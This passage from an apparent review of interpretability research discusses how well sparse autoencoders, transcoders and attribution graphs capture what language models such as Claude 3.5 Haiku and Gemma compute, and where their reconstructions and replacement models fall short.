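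The soft-frozen SAE's labels predicted with 88% accuracy whether a feature fired, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE. The two also did about equally well on a test of causal editing, which changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there. Researchers often cite successful edits of this kind as evidence that a label is more than a coincidence.

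"Soft-frozen" directions are much less random than the name suggests, however. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.6 is far above chance. The encoder was also free to learn any weights.

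The fully frozen versions lost much more. An ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for one with a frozen decoder and 60% for one with a frozen encoder. The frozen versions scored about 0.6 on causal editing, and the ordinary SAE scored a little over 0.7. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that were more than 70% accurate. Learning clearly improves an SAE on these measures.

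One common test barely distinguished the frozen SAEs from ordinary ones. It picks the single feature that best separates texts about a concept from other texts, and at one sparsity setting the SAE with a frozen decoder and the ordinary one both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues think this happens because, among 73,728 features, a few will match almost any concept by luck. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and propose that anyone with a new design first show that it clearly beats the frozen versions.

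## What is in the part that features fail to reconstruct?

The ordinary SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison explained 85% of the variance in Gemma's activations and left out the other 15%. Even an accurate label describes only what an SAE kept. The omitted part can matter, since DeepMind's probes on SAE reconstructions lost accuracy on unfamiliar harmful prompts. Anthropic's attribution graphs contain "error nodes" for a similar remainder. Some researchers expect larger dictionaries to turn most of this remainder into ordinary features. Others think part of it has a form that sparse features cannot capture.

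### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers usually judge a reconstruction in two ways. The fraction of variance explained compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (average ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average ‖x − x̄‖²)

The other measure is how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises when researchers replace x with x̂ at one layer. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

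An invented example shows how much these can differ. An activation has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on whether the text is prose or code. The second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. Each number takes its two values equally often. The next word is "is" or "are", and later layers choose it using only the second number, giving the right word a probability of 90%.

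Suppose an SAE reconstructs the prose-or-code number perfectly but always returns 0 for the singular-or-plural number. It explains 100 of the total variance of 100 + 1 = 101, or 99%. But the model no longer has the information that separates singular from plural, so it gives each word a probability of 50%, and its loss rises from −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

Real SAEs show a milder version of this. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Doubling the target number of active features from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions.

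The loss measure can also make an SAE look better than it is, depending on how researchers report it. Many papers give the percentage of loss "recovered" compared with setting the whole activation to zero, which severely degrades the model's predictions. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 with zeros and is 2.2 with the SAE, the SAE recovers 9.8 of 10 points, or 98%. The remaining gap of 0.2 can be as large as the difference in loss between a strong model and a much weaker one.

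In June 2024, OpenAI researchers Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss. They thought it more natural to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI listed this among the limitations in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024).

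### Where the figures stand

Templeton and colleagues' figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet dates from May 2024. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used DeepMind's public Gemma Scope SAEs from 2024, selecting ones that had about 16,000 features each and roughly 100 active per token. On the study's prompts, these SAEs explained 94% of the variance at the first layer but only 47% at layer 22. Because the SAEs are from 2024, these results don't show what the best current methods can do.

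Such numbers aren't evidence of a trend, because they come from different models, layers, texts and levels of sparsity. Some papers also calculate "variance explained" without subtracting x̄, which gives a higher score. A few extreme tokens can distort the score too. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. These tokens had activations ten to a hundred times as long as any others, and the formula squares the errors.

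A high reconstruction score also doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that these scores, like label scores, were similar for trained and random models in many settings.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee, who later co-wrote Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested whether an SAE's errors change a model's output more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee ran 2 million tokens through GPT-2 small, an old open model from OpenAI, and at one layer at a time replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point exactly as far from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

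SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter vectors than the original activations, but Gurnee ruled this out as the cause of the gap because shortening an activation by the same amount without changing its direction had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so errors building up over a passage did not cause it.

Several other explanations were possible. The SAEs might have needed more training, or GPT-2 might be unusual. The sparsity penalty might discourage features that are active most of the time. For example, GPT-2 represents a token's position in about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing it accurately would require about 20 active features. Some of the model's features might not be linear directions. Random points might also be an unfair comparison. If half of a model's dimensions don't affect its output, about half of a random error has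 no effect, whereas an SAE's error may fall mainly in the other half.

The unfair comparison explained much of the gap. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. They moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two other activations. These errors generally did about as much damage as the SAE's, although this varied between layers.

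SAE errors do not seem unusually harmful for their size. They are still more harmful than random noise, which suggests that SAEs leave out things the model responds to. Researchers can also train an SAE to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that SAEs of this kind generally have large reconstruction errors but do little damage to the output. However, they might preserve the output by changing how the model computes it, which would not help explain how the original model works.

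### What a linear map can recover from the error

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that much of the error in SAE reconstructions can be predicted from the original activations, so it isn't just noise. The paper used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, it fitted the linear map that best predicted the error vector from the original activation, then tested the map on held-out activations.

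The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A similar prediction of the error's squared length explained between 70% and 95%. Evidently, the SAEs consistently failed to learn large regions of activation space. Larger SAEs also tended to do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues then compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same number of active features. In larger dictionaries, the part of the error that a linear map could predict was smaller. The rest of the error hardly changed in the middle layers of both Gemma models and fell somewhat in other layers.

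They explain this by treating the error as a sum:

error = features missing from the dictionary + dense parts of the activation + mistakes in the features already learned

"Dense" here means anything that isn't built from a few directions that are only occasionally active, including noise. A larger dictionary adds missing features but may not reduce the dense material or the SAE's own mistakes. The team guesses that the predictable part of the error is mostly missing features and dense material, and that the rest is mostly the SAE's mistakes.

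They checked this on activations they had made from an SAE's own output, so they knew which features were present. They hid some features, added noise to stand in for the other two terms, and tried to estimate the amount of each kind of noise. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The method did not work when they built the activations from random directions, so it depends on real activations resembling SAE output, which is part of the dispute.

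They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma SAE. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the SAE trained on the unpredictable part, and its feature labels were about five percentage points more accurate. These differences fit their theory but are small. Leaving out either part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the unpredictable part also affects the model's predictions.

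A linear map also cannot cleanly read features that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two rarely active features share one dimension. Any linear readout misses at least half the variance of each, while a readout with a ReLU can recover nearly all of it if the features are rare enough. Some of the error that Engels and colleagues could not predict may therefore still consist of missing features.

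When the team kept the SAEs' dictionaries but searched for better feature activations for each input, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the unpredictable part barely changed. If that part does come from the SAE's mistakes, the problem is more likely to be the dictionary's directions than how the encoder uses them.

Gao and colleagues had already found signs of a similar floor in GPT-4. Their formula for the share of variance left unexplained fitted the data much better when they included a term that does not depend on dictionary size. With k active features per token, that term is

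exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" fits a formula for reconstruction error that includes a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. With 128 active features per token (k = 128), this term is about 0.18. If the formula held at every size, even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18% of the variance unexplained. The paper suggests that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise.

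### Features too rare to find

Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah set out "The Next Five Hurdles" in the company's July 2024 Circuits Update. A year earlier, Olah would have called superposition the field's most important problem. After the progress with SAEs, Olah was optimistic that researchers could work on many of the remaining hurdles in parallel.

In a companion note, Olah estimated how many features were still missing. Anthropic's dictionary of 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places. Olah concluded that the model probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, or more than a billion. A month earlier, OpenAI had suggested that a full map of a leading model might need billions or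 trillions of features.

Olah called these rare features a kind of dark matter. Features rarer than some threshold might be effectively impossible to find without a big improvement in the method. More computing power would help in principle but might never be enough in practice. Engels and colleagues later used "dark matter" for everything an SAE fails to explain, whatever the cause.

Large dictionaries do lack features for some ordinary concepts, such as certain London boroughs, but it is less clear that missing rare features could account for most of the error. A feature for one coffee shop is inactive on nearly every token, so rare features could account for most of the error only if there were so many that a typical token activated several of them.

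Features that an SAE misses may also affect the ones it finds. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out which concepts an ideally trained dictionary can leave in its error. It can leave out a concept that varies freely whether or not the learned features are active. But suppose it has a feature for "dog" and none for "labrador". Labradors occur only when "dog" is active, so training shifts the dog feature towards labradors, and the label "dog" would be slightly wrong.

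### Structure that does not fit single, sparse directions

Some of what a model represents seems to be active much of the time. SAEs often learn a few dense features, which fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and many researchers had dismissed these as faults of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They removed from the activations all the directions covered by an SAE's dense features, and a new SAE trained on what was left learned hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse features, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The dense features therefore came from the model's activations and not just from the training method.

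Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Feature activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features for a quantity that can be positive or negative. Dorrell proved for a simple one-dimensional case that the best SAE uses one feature if the quantity is active less than half the time and an opposite pair if it is active more often.

Some dense features track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others are harder to label because their meaning seems to depend on the text. In one passage, one side of a pair of these features was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with 11 such pairs and asked a language model which side each continuation resembled. At most about 5% of its answers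 were "unclear" when it compared the continuation with examples from the same passage, but 53% to 80% were "unclear" when the examples came from other passages. The pair may mark whatever topic is current, although the team could not rule out a fixed meaning too abstract to recognise.

Brian Chen and Josh Batson found something similar at a much larger scale in Anthropic's Circuits Update of April 2025. They offered plausible meanings for six of the ten densest features in the 30-million-feature stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though they had expected such a large dictionary to split dense features into rarer ones. So density alone does not prevent an SAE from representing something, though representing it can use up many of the few features allowed on each token.

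A representation can also need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and others that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Olah discussed this possibility in the July 2024 update, giving the example of a model that places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt easily to features like this, provided they still add together and scaling them up makes them stronger. If they did not, it would be "back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues mention one such case, in small recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks, where other researchers found "onion-like" features that no set of directions captures.

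Another experiment suggests that a list of active features leaves out something about real activations. Small changes to a real activation in GPT-2 have little effect on the output until they reach a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features to match the statistics and geometry of real ones lacked this stable region. The difference could still come from a subtler pattern of co-occurrence among features, so this is only indirect evidence for a different kind of structure.

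### What would tell the explanations apart

Reconstruction error can shrink as a dictionary grows even if the SAE hasn't found the structure the model uses. Suppose a model represents the time of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has one feature for each day but can use only one at a time. Midnight between two days is about 25.7° from the nearest feature, so the SAE misses sin²(25.7°), or 19%, of the squared length. With 70 evenly spaced features, it would never miss more than 0.2%, but it would have cut the circle into 70 arbitrary pieces without finding the circle itself. Dorrell shows that in the extreme case a dictionary can reach the lowest possible training loss with a separate feature for every activation in the data.

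A floor is not conclusive either, since features too rare for any affordable SAE would also remain in the error.

A better experiment would give two SAEs the same number of parameters and active units. One would use its extra capacity for ordinary features. The other would use it either for a small set of directions that are always available, as Engels and colleagues propose, or for units that each cover a plane instead of a line. If the second SAE explained much more variance and did much less damage to the model's predictions, the error would contain a lot of dense or multi-dimensional structure. If ordinary features did just as well, researchers would need to look at the new ones. They would support Olah's picture of undiscovered features if they were new concepts that reappeared with different seeds and changed the model's predictions in distinct ways, but not if they were finer slices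 of the same few surfaces.

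## Does the replacement model compute the way the original does?

An SAE describes a model's activations at one layer. The attribution graphs behind the Dallas and "rabbit" examples also describe how the model gets from one layer to the next, which is a riskier claim. Replacing part of the computation with something simpler can give researchers a false account of what the model does, because two programs can produce the same output by different methods, as different sorting algorithms do. An awkward set of features may make activations hard to follow, but it doesn't create this problem. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admitted underestimating how big a change it was when researchers began replacing parts of the computation in 2024.

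### How researchers build a graph

The replacement model uses a transcoder in place of the original's MLP layers. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features, as in an SAE. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this method to follow features through MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper published with the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

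The activations of the features at layer ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ is the residual stream at that layer. JumpReLU turns every value below a learned threshold into zero and leaves the others alone. The CLT predicts the layer's MLP output by adding up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

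loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ aᵢ^ℓ)

y^ℓ is the true MLP output, λ and c are constants, and ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoder directions. The tanh function levels off at 1, so this penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their strengths.

The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The team ran many of its tests on a smaller 18-layer research model. The largest CLT for that model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and left 11.5% unexplained.

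The replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer's output replaced by the CLT's prediction. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the team makes a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt it studies. The team runs the original model on the prompt and records the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the divisors used to rescale activations. The local model keeps both fixed at their recorded values. The team then corrects each predicted MLP output by adding the difference between the original output and the prediction. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs.

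With attention and rescaling fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. If feature s has activation a_s and its connection to feature t has weight w, then s contributes a_s × w to t. The contributions to t add up to its value before the threshold.

This invented graph is for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" has an activation of 2.0, "capital" has an activation of 3.0, and "Texas" has a threshold of 1.5.

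| From | To | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" | 2.0 × 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Error node | "Texas" | fixed | 1.0 |
| "Texas" | Output "Austin" | 4.0 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Dallas" | Output "Austin" | 2.0 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "capital" | Output "Austin" | 3.0 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | Output "Austin" | fixed | 1.0 |

The inputs to "Texas" add up to 4.0, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 4.0. The inputs to "Austin" add up to 5.0, which is the word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

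A real graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it next. To measure each node's influence, they ignore signs, rescale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 100%, and multiply these shares along every path to the output. In the example, an error node supplies 25% of the input to "Texas", which supplies 40% of the input to "Austin", so this path carries 10% of the influence on the answer. The other error node supplies 20% of the input to "Austin" directly, which brings the error nodes' total to 30%. If "Dallas" and "capital" get all their input from the words of the prompt, those words account for the other 70%, and this share is the graph's replacement score. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, typically about one in ten, and reduces the number of connections by a factor of about 500.

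Someone then groups the remaining features by hand. On one prompt, the team merged three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered was that the word begins with D. The groups can be loose, and the one for Michael Jordan included a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". Grouping is hard to avoid, though, because the features are so narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the work.

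The last step is to test the graph by changing features in the original model. In the example, switching off "Dallas" lowers "Texas" by 3.0, to 1.0. That is below the threshold, so "Texas" switches off too. According to the graph, the score for "Austin" should then drop by 2.8, to 2.2.

### An exact match by construction

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on its prompt, however good the CLT is. Even if the CLT predicted nothing, the error nodes would supply everything and the outputs would still match. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare the local model to an approximation that matches a curve near one point but may diverge from it farther away. The corrections are also specific to one prompt, so, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the local model behaves identically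 to the original only on that prompt.

In the Dallas example, the graph keeps the error node's contribution to "Texas" at 1.0 even after someone switches off "Dallas". In the original model, that 1.0 might come from something else about Dallas that the CLT missed, so it might disappear too.

The uncorrected replacement model is a harder test because it has no error nodes. With the largest CLT, it chose the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. The team left out easy tokens by selecting only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gave a figure of about 50% in November 2026. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure: a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched it on 98.7% of tokens. But those tokens came from prompts for that study's own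 tasks, so the two figures don't show that the method improved.

A second measure is how much of a graph consists of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a single example, a graph of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph's replacement score was 0.61, so error nodes accounted for 39% of the influence on the answer. Its completeness score was 0.80, but that measure is more lenient because it is based only on the direct inputs to important nodes and doesn't follow each path back to its start. With a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a CLT, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

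Error nodes can hide the behaviour a safety researcher wants to explain. When the team asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A graph also leaves out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer partly because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented that answer.

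### What the interventions show

Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature, one at a time, in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with what the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but many links could still be wrong. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, the effects in the two models became less alike, and their sizes diverged much more than their directions. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse, so making the CLT bigger may not fix this.

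Some successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the graph has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Texas", suppressing "Dallas" in the original is almost certain to weaken "Texas", because the researchers used the same directions to calculate the link and to test it. Checking whether "Austin" weakens too is more informative. In their case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and kept the range with the biggest effect. To change the answer, they often had to push features to negative values or well above their usual ones. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

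Their addition example shows how easy it is to read too much into one result. When the team suppressed features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had found the last digit by adding the remaining 9 to itself. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, Haiku answered 91, although adding the remaining 6 to itself would have given 92.

The team calls this kind of validation "very coarse". It can still support a single step in the graph, as swapping Texas features for California ones did, but it is much weaker evidence that the graph includes every step or places each one in the right layer.

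### Transcoders that find another way

Olah built a small case in which a transcoder definitely learns the wrong mechanism. The original network returns the absolute value of each number it receives, using two ReLU units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on this network learned almost exactly the same units. Olah then repeated one input, 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced the whole output by itself. The original network has no feature specific to that input. The sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut because it activates one feature instead of three.

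The transcoder's answer is still right, but small changes to the input reveal the difference. In the original, raising the first number changes only the first output. In the transcoder, it makes the memorised feature fire more strongly and so raises the first three outputs together. The table of all such responses, with one entry for each pair of an input and an output, is called a Jacobian. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two tables:

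‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted some of the others. Comparing full Jacobians would take an enormous amount of compute in a large model, but researchers can estimate the penalty with far less by using random directions. Olah presented the repair as very preliminary. A transcoder might learn to reduce the penalty without computing the way the original does, and an exact match might be undesirable in a model with superposition.

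A CLT can also skip steps, because its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows this with a two-layer network that checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer computes intermediate results for each pair, and the second combines them. The CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph based on the CLT would show one step where the original network takes two.

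The training penalty favours one feature that writes to several layers over separate features for each layer. A feature that writes with a length of 1 to each of four layers has a joined decoder of length √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write with a length of 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Penalising the length for each layer separately might help, but someone who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

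Ameisen and colleagues had warned of the same risk in March 2025. On a prompt about capitals and countries, separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The CLT moved all of them to layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the CLT hid this.

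The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different accounts of a real model. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and it predicts "sell" at the right place in a list of verbs. In the separate transcoders' graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words about selling. The CLT's graph goes almost straight from the words of the licence to the answer, which suggests pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence, so Gemma probably uses something that is missing from the CLT's graph. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the rest of the CLT's graph could be correct.

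One reader of this work cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. That standard is sensible for many purposes, but it isn't enough to tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it, because the model can give the same answer either way.

### Comparing mechanisms in real models

Researchers can compare Jacobians in real models even when they don't know the true circuit. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* for Gemma 3 4B, using transcoders that each cover one layer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder they examined most closely scored about 0.3. Features that closely resembled one of the model's own neurons accounted for almost all of that score, and the other features scored about 0.05 by themselves.

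This is the most direct evidence so far that much of what a transcoder learns doesn't follow the original's computation. The evidence is limited because a Jacobian measures only responses to tiny changes, and most of the study doesn't cover CLTs. The researchers briefly examined two public CLTs and found that features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons less. They took this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't reflect what the original model does.

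Anthropic had been working on a possible replacement for transcoders since at least July 2025. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replaced features with a set of small linear operations, only a few of which are active at a time:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The first part determines whether operation t is active and how strongly, and U_t V_t is the operation itself. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, while one of these operations can write in many directions, depending on x. It could therefore in principle apply one general rule where a transcoder needs a separate feature for each case.

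The smallest of the new networks reconstructed the MLP output of one Haiku layer better than transcoders that took 1,024 times as much computation to train. On the 18-layer model, the new networks also matched the original's Jacobian much better than transcoders did, and the transcoders' match seemed to get worse as they got larger. But the new method is harder to interpret. Its operations have no fixed output direction to label, and some seem redundant, such as a "France" operation that turns a "France" feature into a "Paris" one. The note calls these results incomplete.

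### What other groups found

In 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint account of their attempts to reproduce the method. They reported that the graphs generally made sense, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some parts. Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, also linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut. In Llama 3.2 1B, other researchers found features that track where a clause ends. Changing these features changed how the model continued ambiguous phrases such as "Because the suspect changed the file". By then people had made more than 7,000 graphs with a public tool on Neuronpedia.

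These replications show that other groups can use the method successfully. They are weaker evidence that the graphs are faithful, because a flaw in transcoders would affect every group that uses them. A better check is to test the method on a mechanism that researchers already understand from other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. The CLT found interpretable features that promoted the right numbers, but many of them responded only to a narrow range of years, so the mechanism looked somewhat different than it had in the earlier study. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

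Accounts of how models do addition also conflict. Other researchers had earlier found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show a collection of separate features, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. According to the joint account, transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometric structure. Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but only the helix would explain how one method works for many sums.

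The groups also tried training GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions as well as its MLP outputs. The gap in predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. So a transcoder that imitates a model's output better doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph. In many cases, the researchers still couldn't trace the important part of a circuit because of error nodes.

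### Small circuits that are right for the wrong reason

Another objection concerns pruning, in which researchers delete most of a network and search for the smallest part that still gives the right answers. In a very large network, the part they find may give those answers only because the effects of all the deletions happen to cancel out.

A participant in Anthropic's fellows programme found clear cases of this in small transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, an OpenAI design meant to make circuits easier to read. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and a circuit of about 10 parts was enough. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit for this nonsense task, with about 30 parts and more than 95% accuracy.

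A second task used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In all the sentences used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. Many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the original model gave the right answer 81% of the time. These circuits looked simple and did well on the sentences used to find them, but did not work the way the model does.

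The objection applies less strongly to attribution graphs. Anthropic's pruning ranks nodes by calculated influence and doesn't search for a set that produces the right answer. The graph's scores also count the influence of removed nodes as error. The researcher who ran the tests expected attribution graphs to be more faithful for much the same reason, but thought someone should check. One way to check any small circuit is to remove many random selections of the parts it leaves out, or selections chosen to do as much damage as possible. If the circuit is right, none of these removals should change the model's answer.

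### The attention that the graphs left out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. Fixed attention patterns are one reason a graph can fail. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that Haiku chose B because it attended to B, without explaining how it identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

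Four months later Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offered a repair. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and it gives each pair of tokens a score. If SAE features describe both tokens, the score breaks down into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

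Here i indexes the features on the attending token, j indexes those on the token it may attend to, d is a feature's direction, and W_QK is the head's weight matrix. The largest terms show which combinations of features make the head attend to that token.

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads attended to names, particularly those of aunts or uncles. When the team suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" in those heads, Haiku produced common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark an answer as correct. The team could change Haiku's answer by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option.

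To keep track of which heads carry each link, the team's repair replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream. As a result, links through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The method shows why a token got a high score but doesn't automatically show why competing tokens got lower ones. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a few interpretable components in the space where heads compare tokens.

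### From one prompt to the whole model

Even a perfectly faithful graph explains only one answer. To predict what a model will do on an unfamiliar prompt, researchers would need connections that hold in general. A CLT provides such connections where attention plays no part, because the weight between two features is then the same on every prompt. But many of these weights, called interference weights, arise only because millions of features share the same residual stream and their directions overlap. An interference weight can strongly connect two features that are never active together.

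Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game had no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together. But this method relies heavily on co-activation statistics, and it misses cases in which one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote that avoiding this problem was the main reason Anthropic's team had turned to graphs of single prompts. *Sparsely Connected Cross Layer Transcoders* proposes training the CLT so that most pairs of features have no connection, which would also remove the need for an arbitrary pruning threshold. In 2026 Anthropic identified an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. Helpful and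 harmful weights occurred at every size, so keeping only the strongest connections would discard parts of real circuits and leave some interference weights in place.

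## Do features beat simpler methods in use?

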